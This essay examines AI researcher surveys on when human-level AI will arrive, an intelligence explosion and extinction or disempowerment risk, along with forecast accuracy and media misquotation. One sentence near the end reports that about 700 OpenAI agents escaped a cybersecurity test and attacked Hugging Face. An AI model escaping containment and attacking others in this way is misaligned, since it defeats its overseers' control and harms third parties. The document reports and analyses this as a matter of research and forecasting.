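The forecast for folding laundry was too early. Respondents gave even odds that a robot would match the quality and speed of the median clothing store employee by early 2022, but a year later Levermore found no robot that did. A video of a robot folding a shirt wouldn't be enough to show that this standard has been met today. Similarly, a driverless truck on one motorway route wouldn't meet the milestone for replacing truck drivers, which requires a machine to do the whole occupation better and more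 cheaply.

People may never agree on whether AI has reached the bestseller milestone. It requires only that a machine-written novel be good enough to make the list, which nobody can test directly. Sales depend on publicity and the author's name as well as the text, so a good enough novel could sell poorly. An author could also use a machine and not admit it.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The most striking milestone that may have been reached early is in mathematics. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the examples named in the 2023 milestone. The problem is to determine whether a smooth flow under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, always stays smooth or can develop a *singularity*, a point where the equations break down.

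OpenAI says its system proved that a fluid that starts at rest can develop a singularity in finite time when a smooth force acts on it. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company started on September 1, using an internal model more capable than its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, and verification with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, took another 17 hours.

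News reports differ on whether this settles the problem. Quanta Magazine ran the headline *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that the proof passed the check in Lean, but quotes the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink, who doubts that anyone has yet verified all of it, "certainly not on the human side". The paper is 166 pages long. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem the Clay Mathematics Institute posed. The institute also requires publication in an approved outlet, followed by a waiting period, before it accepts a solution. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize.

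Even a correct proof might not meet the milestone, which requires a machine to solve the problem "without more input from humans". OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents. Scientific American reports that two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had laid groundwork over the past few years. It also reports that a third, Tristan Buckmaster, says the system was prompted only after the company had heard about his own team's work. Reading published papers is surely allowed, since mathematicians do it too. But if the prompt included an unpublished idea for the proof, the system had the kind of human help that the milestone excludes.

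If the proof holds and the machines did the work themselves, the milestone came about 24 years before its 50% year. Science News reports an estimated cost in the millions of dollars, but that doesn't count against the result, because feasibility depends on what the best-resourced laboratories can do. The result would also contradict the expected order, in which a machine would write a bestseller long before solving such a problem.

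### The expert panel's early record

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. That condition is easier to meet, since a dispute over who had the key idea wouldn't matter. Such a solution in 2026 wouldn't refute the forecast, but it would come early in the forecast period.

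The panel's median forecast was also too low for LiveCodeBench Pro, which tests models on problems from programming contests. The median expert forecast a score of 14% on its hard problems for 2026, and AI has reached 33% on one problem set. Problem sets can differ in difficulty, so this comparison may overstate the error. Some experts may also have come much closer than the median, since about half of the variation across all the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

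A list of recent surprises is a biased sample because milestones reached earlier than predicted are easier to notice than those that are late. A claimed proof of a Millennium problem makes news around the world, but nobody reports each year that machines still haven't mastered *Angry Birds*. Levermore avoided this bias by scoring every question on a list fixed in advance.

### From narrow tasks to HLMI

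The errors on text, code and mathematics are some evidence that researchers underestimate AI and that HLMI will come before 2042. This evidence isn't conclusive, because HLMI requires machines to do every task, and its date therefore depends on the last one they master.

The same errors on individual skills can make HLMI arrive earlier or later than forecast, depending on which skill researchers expected to come last. Suppose HLMI needed only two skills, and AI learned to prove theorems 20 years earlier than researchers expected and to fold laundry 10 years later. If they had expected laundry in 2030 and theorems in 2050, HLMI would arrive in 2040, ten years earlier than forecast. If they had expected theorems in 2030 and laundry in 2050, it would arrive in 2060, ten years later than forecast.

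The tasks that respondents to the 2023 survey put last include both mathematics, such as proving publishable theorems and solving a famous open problem, and physical work, such as surgery and wiring a house. If machines have mastered the mathematics early, the date of HLMI depends more on the physical work, where the 2016 forecasts were too early. But machines that are good at research and programming could help build better robots, so progress on intellectual tasks could bring the physical ones forward. The milestone record doesn't show how strong that effect would be.

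Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to long-range questions. Levermore found no evidence on whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over decades.

Levermore suggested that his results should make people slightly more doubtful of estimates that differ from the experts' predicted wait by more than a factor of 1.5. For the 2016 forecast of a 45-year wait for HLMI, estimates within that factor run from 2046 to about 2083. By December 2024, researchers' own forecast had moved to 2042, earlier than that range.

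## What researchers expect after human-level AI

Besides asking when HLMI will arrive, the ESPAI asks how fast technology would advance afterward and whether the result would be good or bad for humanity. The answers on what follows HLMI are probabilities rather than dates, and many are conditional on HLMI existing.

### Three questions about an intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an *intelligence explosion* in the 1960s. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines it as AI developing more advanced AI, which then develops even more advanced AI, faster and better each time. The ESPAI has three questions about this. Each respondent got only one of them, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a copy of the results page, so the medians below come from different groups of respondents.

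| What respondents judged | Median, 2016 | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the argument for an explosion is broadly correct | Even chance | Even chance |
| Dramatically faster global technological progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% |

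In the first question, respondents rate how likely it is that an argument is broadly correct. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that within five years this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times as fast. The answer "even chance" covers probabilities from 41% to 60%.

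The other two questions ask how likely faster progress and vastly superior AI are after HLMI. Respondents thought faster progress was more likely over both periods, which makes sense because machines only slightly better than human researchers could still speed up progress a great deal if there were millions of them. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given similar answers about superintelligence, 10% within two years and 75% within thirty, though they were counting from a less capable machine.

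The median respondent gave an 80% probability that progress would become dramatically faster within thirty years of HLMI. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant didn't expect an intelligence explosion overall but gave the possibility substantial credence, which is true only of a sudden explosion.

### Do these answers fit together?

Researchers' answers about what follows human-level AI seem inconsistent at first sight. They gave roughly even odds to an argument for a tenfold speedup in technological progress in under five years, but only a 20% chance to a dramatic speedup within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

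The difference between two years and five explains much of this. If a speedup were equally likely in every year after HLMI, respondents' 20% chance within two years would imply a 43% chance within five (1 − 0.8^2.5), just inside the "even chance" range. But the same rate would imply a chance of over 96% within thirty years, and respondents gave 80%, so they presumably think the yearly chance falls over time. A straight line between their two-year and thirty-year answers gives only 26% for five years. Their implied five-year figure is therefore probably between 26% and 43%, which is below even odds.

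The wording could explain the rest, because the argument claims only that the feedback loop *could* make progress ten times faster. Someone might give the argument a 50% chance of being correct and, if it is, the speedup a 60% chance of happening, which makes the chance of both 30%.

The starting points also differ, because the argument assumes that AI systems already do nearly all research, whereas HLMI requires only that they be able to. If laboratories and companies took three years to hand the work over, a respondent who fully accepted the argument could still expect no speedup in the first two years after HLMI. Alternatively, AI might take over research before it can do surgery or wire a house. Much of the speedup would then come before HLMI, and progress might not get dramatically faster afterward.

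The answers about professions conflict with the forecasts for full automation of labor (FAOL), but much less than the dates suggest. In 2023 the 50% year for FAOL was about 70 years after the one for HLMI, which makes a 60% chance that machines will be vastly better at every profession within thirty years of HLMI look much too high. However, the 60% assumes that HLMI has arrived, and its chance of arriving by 2047 was only 50% in the 2023 forecast. Together, these answers imply at least a 30% chance (0.5 × 0.6) of such machines by 2077. A straight line between the published points of the FAOL forecast also gives about 30% by 2077. Some conflict remains because HLMI could arrive after 2047 and still leave time for such machines by 2077, which would raise the first estimate above 30%.

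The 2023 answers give a 50% chance that HLMI arrives by 2047. If the 20% chance of a dramatic speedup within the following two years applies whenever HLMI arrives, the chance of both is about 10%. Anyone who reports that researchers see "an even chance of an intelligence explosion" is treating a judgment about an argument as a forecast, and is giving a figure five times as high as this estimate.

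### An earlier date, the same aftermath

The year by which researchers expected a 50% chance of HLMI moved 14 years earlier between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, but only one of the five medians in the table changed, by ten percentage points. Portfolio gives no 2024 figures for these questions.

Researchers seem to have changed their minds about when HLMI will arrive but hardly at all about what will follow. Because they estimate the timing of later events relative to HLMI's arrival, the expected dates of those events moved earlier too. The 50% year for HLMI moved from 2061 in the first survey to 2047 in the third, so the date thirty years after it moved from 2091 to 2077.

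Opinions may also have changed without affecting the medians. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 10% and 20%, so a median can stay the same while many answers around it shift. The "even chance" range is 20 points wide, so typical opinion could have risen from 42% to 59% without leaving it.

Since the last wave, there has been some new evidence on whether AI already speeds up its own development. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI development at the company Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Even if the estimate is right, it covers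 only one company's progress on well-specified tests. The ESPAI's argument is about a tenfold speedup in technology in general, including things like drugs and aircraft that people have to test in the physical world.

### Good and bad outcomes

The ESPAI also asks every respondent to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity: extremely good (such as rapid growth in human flourishing), on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (such as human extinction).

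| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, median | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad, mean | not given | 14% | 9% |
| Respondents who gave "extremely bad" at least 10% | not given | 48% | 38% |

Grace and colleagues report that 68% of respondents in 2023 considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these, 48% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

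Between 2022 and 2023, the average probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell by about a third, even though the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Differences between the two samples could explain some of that fall, because only 559 people answered this question in 2022, compared with 2,704 in 2023.

### Extinction or disempowerment

Near the end of the questionnaire, each respondent also gets one of three more direct questions. In the general version, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer in 2023 was 5%. The second version covers only cases caused by a loss of control over AI systems, and its 2023 median was 10%. The third, which AI Impacts added in 2023, covers only the next 100 years, and its median was 5%.

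AI Impacts included disempowerment to cover outcomes that are effectively the end of humanity even if people survive. For example, if machines ran every government and company and people could never regain any say in what happened to them, a respondent could reasonably count this as similarly permanent and severe, even though humans had not gone extinct.

Because of the broader wording, the answers can't show how likely respondents think literal extinction is. In the FAQ, Katja Grace says there is some evidence that extinction makes up only a small part of the total, because some respondents wrote in comments about other catastrophes, and AI researchers often seem more worried about those. She warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead. Headlines about the 2023 survey did this, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, by reporting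 that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked about extinction alone. According to Grace and colleagues, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts' figure is lower than the ESPAI's 5% for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, as one would expect. But because the tournament had so few AI experts, the 95% confidence interval around their median ran from about 0.5% to 10%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

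The disagreement between answers to the ESPAI's own two sets of questions is harder to explain. In 2023 the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 9%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for that year's general question about extinction or disempowerment. The first question assumes that HLMI exists and the second doesn't, which should make the first answer higher, since AI has fewer ways to cause a catastrophe in a world without HLMI.

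Respondents may have put some kinds of disempowerment under "on balance bad" instead of "extremely bad". A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* suggested that some people think severe disempowerment would be good. The question format could also matter, because someone dividing 100% among five outcomes has to lower the others to give one a high number, while someone filling in a single blank does not.

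### The rise in 2024

In the 2024 wave, the median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10%. Portfolio puts the mean at 18.3%, only about two percentage points higher than in 2023.

The median doubled because it can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people in every hundred change their answers. Many people answer exactly 5% or exactly 10%, and few choose anything in between. In 2023, 47% of those who got the general question gave at least 10%, and the median jumps to 10% once that share passes one half.

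Combining all three versions gives a better measure of the change. About 46.5% of respondents gave at least 10% in 2023, weighting each version by the number of people who answered it, and 51% did in 2024. With 2,637 answers in 2023 and 1,489 in 2024, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than one time in fifty. Researchers probably became somewhat more worried, unless the lower response rate in 2024 changed who answered, but they didn't become twice as worried.

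The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. In 2024, 26% of respondents gave at least a 25% chance, while the 49% who gave less than 10% can have contributed at most five percentage points to the combined mean of 18.2%. The 10% median and the 18% mean are both accurate, but only the median describes a typical respondent, and newspapers can report whichever figure suits their story.

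### Probabilities without a date

None of these figures is an estimate of when a catastrophe would happen. The five-way question is about the long run after HLMI, and two of the three direct questions have no time limit. Suppose Ruth, who in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2053, thinks it has a 5% chance of turning out extremely badly whenever it arrives. She then gives a 2.5% chance that HLMI arrives by 2053 and eventually turns out extremely badly, but the catastrophe could come at any time after HLMI arrives, even centuries later.

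A researcher who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe may still worry more about other effects of AI. Portfolio reports that when O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers an open question about their primary concern, only 3% named existential risk. In the 2024 ESPAI, 83% of respondents thought AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% thought so of powerful AI with badly set goals and 43% of an AI-caused catastrophe. People can be more concerned about a harm they already see than about a far worse one they consider unlikely.

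Respondents disagree about whether AI development should slow down. When asked in 2024 which pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% chose faster progress, 34% chose slower progress and 29% chose the current pace. The share who preferred "much slower" progress rose from 5% in 2023 to 9% in 2024, but the total share who preferred slower progress stayed about the same.

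## What the surveys are evidence of, and how they are used

People cite the surveys to support two different claims. The first is that AI researchers, on average, give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. The second is that human-level AI is about as likely as not to arrive by then. The surveys measure opinion directly, if imperfectly, but they are evidence for the second claim only if researchers' opinions are a good guide to the future.

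### What opinion can show by itself

Researchers' beliefs can matter even if their forecasts are wrong. For example, the survey shows that some people who work in AI worry about it ending humanity. Katja Grace points out in the AI Impacts FAQ that people have often assumed nobody in the field has this worry, which would give the public a strong reason to relax if it were true.

On timelines, the surveys also refute the claim that all serious researchers consider human-level AI a fantasy. The 2023 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL, which had later forecast dates, a 10% chance by 2037. Nonresponse doesn't undermine this conclusion, because many published researchers who did respond disagree with the claim. Claims about the typical researcher need more care, since they depend on who answered and how AI Impacts worded the question.

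### The argument from expert opinion

Getting from researchers' opinions to a date takes an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. AI researchers know the technology better than almost anyone else.
2. That knowledge helps them judge when AI will reach abilities that may be decades away.
3. Their individual errors partly cancel in the average.
4. The survey captures their considered judgment.
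5. Therefore, the average forecast is a good guide to when human-level AI will arrive.

**Knowledge of the technology.** Most respondents know one area of AI well, but HLMI covers surgery, plumbing and law. Those who know the newest systems best also seem to have different views from other researchers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more skeptical about explosive growth than researchers at the companies building the most advanced AI. Both groups know the technology, so that knowledge evidently isn't enough to produce agreement.

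Company researchers may deserve more trust because they have seen unreleased systems, but they also have a stake in the technology's success, and people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to join such companies. Either way, the surveys are worth using if researchers know more about AI than the officials and journalists who would otherwise be guessing, and that seems true.

Expertise in AI doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. A heart surgeon, for example, may know exactly what is wrong with today's artificial hearts and still have no idea when a good one will go on sale. Forecasting is a separate skill, and people improve at it by comparing their predictions with what happened.

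Forecasters can quickly find out how accurate they are on short-range questions. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task, measured in human working time, AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened on April 20 was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. METR published its next result on May 8, before the survey closed. Someone who answers many such questions soon learns whether she is habitually too cautious. A researcher who told AI Impacts in 2016 that HLMI would probably take until 2061 may well retire before getting such feedback.

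Researchers' knowledge also becomes less useful the further ahead they forecast. They know which experiments their colleagues are running, which helps them predict the next year or two. The state of AI in 2045 depends on ideas nobody has had yet, and on budgets, chip factories and politics. Even in the short run, abilities can appear abruptly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, which models got much better at once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

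Skilled forecasters have had no feedback on human-level AI either, so asking them instead doesn't solve the problem. A better reply is that a long-range forecast rests partly on judgments about the present, such as how fast AI is improving and what it still can't do. Researchers get some feedback on those judgments, and by early 2023 their 2016 forecasts had been about right on the overall pace of narrow milestones. That record is a reason to take them seriously when they report that progress has sped up, but a much weaker reason to trust their estimates of when machines will be able to do every task.

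**Errors that cancel.** Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares. If *n* respondents each typically miss the true date by σ years, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the average typically misses by

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose the 1,714 people who answered about HLMI in 2023 each typically miss by 30 years. Their average would typically miss by about nine months if their errors were independent, but by more than 13 years if the correlation between their errors were just 0.2. With that correlation, their average would be about as accurate as the average of five people with independent errors, and adding thousands more respondents would hardly help.

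AI researchers could easily make the same errors, because they take similar courses, read the same papers and watch the same product launches. The survey invitation also links to earlier results, so some respondents may have seen the previous forecast date before giving their own. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) provides a more extreme example. It asked 241 language models from 33 developers the ESPAI's question about extinction or disempowerment, and warns that the answers are not independent judgments and probably echo published expert polls, among other training data. Counting these answers as 241 separate opinions would be a mistake, and treating researchers' forecasts as fully independent is a milder version of it.

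Comparing surveys with other kinds of forecast is of limited help, because the people behind surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power are all reacting to the same new AI systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by the research organization RAND, nevertheless calls these methods independent and treats their shared shift toward earlier dates as somewhat reassuring.

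However, forecasts can move together without being wrong. If AI really did speed up in 2023, researchers were right to change theirs at the same time. And however strongly respondents' errors are correlated, their average probability for any given year gets a Brier score at least as good as the average of their individual scores. A planner who uses the average forecast should therefore expect to do at least as well as one who asks a randomly chosen respondent, although both could do badly.

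Respondents may not have thought carefully about their predictions. The questionnaire takes about a quarter of an hour, so most respondents can spend only a few minutes on when HLMI will arrive, and they don't have to give reasons for their predictions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, told Scientific American that he doubts most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis.

The premise that respondents' quick answers draw on relevant experience is probably the weakest of the four. A doctor can recognize a rash at a glance after seeing hundreds of rashes and learning how they turned out, but few respondents in 2023 had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. The typical predicted wait for HLMI also doubled when AI Impacts asked for probabilities instead of years.

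The argument therefore supports a much weaker conclusion than intended. Researchers' forecasts are a good reason to take seriously the possibility of human-level AI within a few decades, but not to plan around 2042 in particular, because the argument doesn't rule out an error of decades in either direction.

### One guess against another

Grace doesn't claim much more than this. She defends the forecasts as better than the unstated guesses that policy already rests on, and adds that doing more dedicated analysis is often a better response to them than acting on the exact numbers. Dietterich similarly wants funding for research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit. Grace and colleagues also warn, in a passage quoted by Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective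 truth".

A published date can make people less careful. An official who knows she is guessing might prepare for several possibilities, but after reading "2047" she might prepare only for that year. How much harm this does depends on the decision. Suppose a government is considering a safety agency that would take ten years to build and would be worth building if there were at least a 5% chance of full automation by 2037. The 2023 forecasts for HLMI and FAOL both give at least that chance, so the conflict between them doesn't matter. But the survey is little help to a medical school that needs to know whether machines will be able to do every job by 2070, because the HLMI forecast implies a chance of about 60% and the FAOL forecast about 27% (by linear interpolation between published points).

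The RAND review recommends treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. It notes that defense planners develop responses to plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. This approach is sensible, but governments still need at least a rough idea of how likely each scenario is, because they can't afford to prepare fully for all of them and must choose which deserve the most money.

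### Published criticism and replies

The critics quoted by Scientific American in 2024 objected mainly to the questions about risk. Dietterich read the questionnaire and declined to take part, partly because respondents must assume in some questions that HLMI will be built. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. His description fits the question in which respondents divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, but not the timing question, where they can write "never" or 0%, or the direct questions about extinction and disempowerment, which don't assume HLMI.

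Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it. He objected that the question about extinction doesn't specify how it would happen. AI Impacts does name a cause, loss of control, in one version. But he has a point, since two people who both answer 10% may be thinking of different catastrophes.

Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received funding from organizations that promote effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. Grace replies in the FAQ that funding for this work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any funder. She adds that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias by paying respondents and then introduce bias for the funders' sake. Funding seems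 more likely to affect which questions AI Impacts asks than how thousands of researchers answer them. On the choice of questions, Grace notes that half of respondents read about everyday risks such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticized the choice of venues, which leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics, FAccT and AIES. She had ignored her own invitation and suspected that busy senior people often do the same. AI Impacts has found no significant difference in HLMI dates by seniority, but its samples were too small to rule one out. Nobody seems to have tested whether researchers in AI ethics would give different dates.

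Breezy Scroll quotes Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University as objecting that polls of AI experts "don't have a good track record", a criticism that applies directly to the dates. The article supports this with 2012 research that supposedly found experts no more accurate than the public. That is presumably Armstrong and Sotala's study, whose comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a spreadsheet error. The study also compared how far in the future people's predicted dates were, rather than their accuracy, which nobody could have measured for most of the predictions.

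The RAND review draws on the same study to describe what it calls *moving horizon* bias, a tendency to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when the forecast is made, though it concedes that the dataset is limited. The first two ESPAI waves gave waits of 45 and 38 years, which don't fit this pattern, but the last two gave 24 and 18 years, which do. The objection will look much stronger if later waves keep giving a wait of about 18 years.

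Experts have no track record of predicting AGI. This is the review's most important criticism of surveys, but it applies to every method the review covers. Prediction markets do well on short-term questions, but bets on distant events tie up people's money for decades. Models based on computing power rely on estimates of the brain's computing power that vary by orders of magnitude. The lack of a track record is a reason to distrust every predicted date for AGI, but it doesn't make any other method better than surveys.

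### What gets lost in quotation

Far more people hear about the surveys than read the papers. According to Grace, the paper on the 2016 wave was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. Most people see only a sentence or two about the results, and those sentences often misstate the findings.

The RAND review is the most careful of these examples, but it gives the wrong definition of HLMI. Its summary includes both of the 2023 dates, 2047 and 2116. Its chapter on forecasting methods, however, lists only 2047 under the key findings from surveys of AI researchers, and mentions full automation of labor later, without its date, as an example of how wording affects answers. The chapter also defines HLMI as Müller and Bostrom's survey did, as a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical human. Anyone who relies on that passage will think researchers gave even odds of this much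 less capable machine only by 2047, when the question was about machines that beat people at every task. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and the authors list "conflated distinct concepts" among the errors they found and corrected, but they may have missed this one.

Gizmodo's article opens with a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity. The question covered permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction. The 5% was the median for versions of the question that didn't mention loss of control, and the version that did had a median of 10%. Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, keeps the full wording but calls 5% the mean. The mean was 16.2%, so the mistake keeps readers from seeing that a large minority gave much higher numbers.

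In November 2026 Aaron Scher of MIRI discussed the survey on TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State. He put researchers' median view at about "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" if development continues. The 10% is the correct median for 2024, but he too left out disempowerment, so the median for "kills us all" is at most 10% and could be far lower. The question also doesn't tell respondents to assume that development continues. Some may have given lower answers because they expect people to stop building AI in time, and on that count his figure may understate the danger they see if development continues.

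Lack of space doesn't explain such changes. TIME largely kept the meaning with "human extinction or similarly severe outcomes", and AI Impacts uses "human extinction or similar" in its own summary. Smartmania's Czech news article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives the 2024 mean and median, the number of answers, the approximate response rate, and the dates of the survey and its publication in one short paragraph. Portfolio also explains that the risk figures are experts' estimates about something unprecedented, not probabilities calculated from past cases.

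It is just as important to mention who answered. The organizers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a slightly changed version of the ESPAI's general question about extinction or disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' average in 2023. The people who chose to attend were not a typical audience, but a headline beginning "Survey finds" could use either number without saying who answered.

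### Answers from December 2024

The 2023 survey closed on October 24 of that year, and Grace and colleagues posted the results about ten weeks later. The 2024 results took 21 months to appear. Early in 2026, the RAND review described the 2023 survey as the most recent large survey of experts because the 2024 results were still unpublished. The review therefore reported 2047, although researchers had given AI Impacts an earlier date more than a year before the review.

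Grace has defended publishing results before journal review, arguing that they are "much more interesting sooner than later". The journal version of the 2023 paper appeared only in October 2025. Around then she described the 2024 results as "coming soon", and they came out eleven months later.

The delay makes the survey a weaker record of current opinion. If the forecast date had kept moving earlier at its latest pace, it would have reached about 2034 by November 2026. This extrapolation isn't a prediction, but it shows how outdated the 2042 forecast could be.

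The delay also makes the survey weaker evidence about the future, because the answers predate nearly two years of progress. For example, respondents could not have known that in July 2026, according to Smartmania, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. Events like this might have led researchers to expect HLMI sooner, or changed only their answers about risk.

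Newer surveys don't show how the ESPAI's respondents would answer now, because they asked different people about different things. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a fairly late date for AGI. In the October 2026 Cybernews poll reported by Playtech, 26.2% of respondents thought AI could already improve itself with little human help.

According to the RAND review, the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* needed two updates within a year because AI was advancing too fast for its annual schedule. AI Impacts could similarly publish a few main results within weeks of closing a survey and leave the full analysis for later. Meanwhile, anyone who quotes 2042 should add that researchers gave that answer in December 2024.
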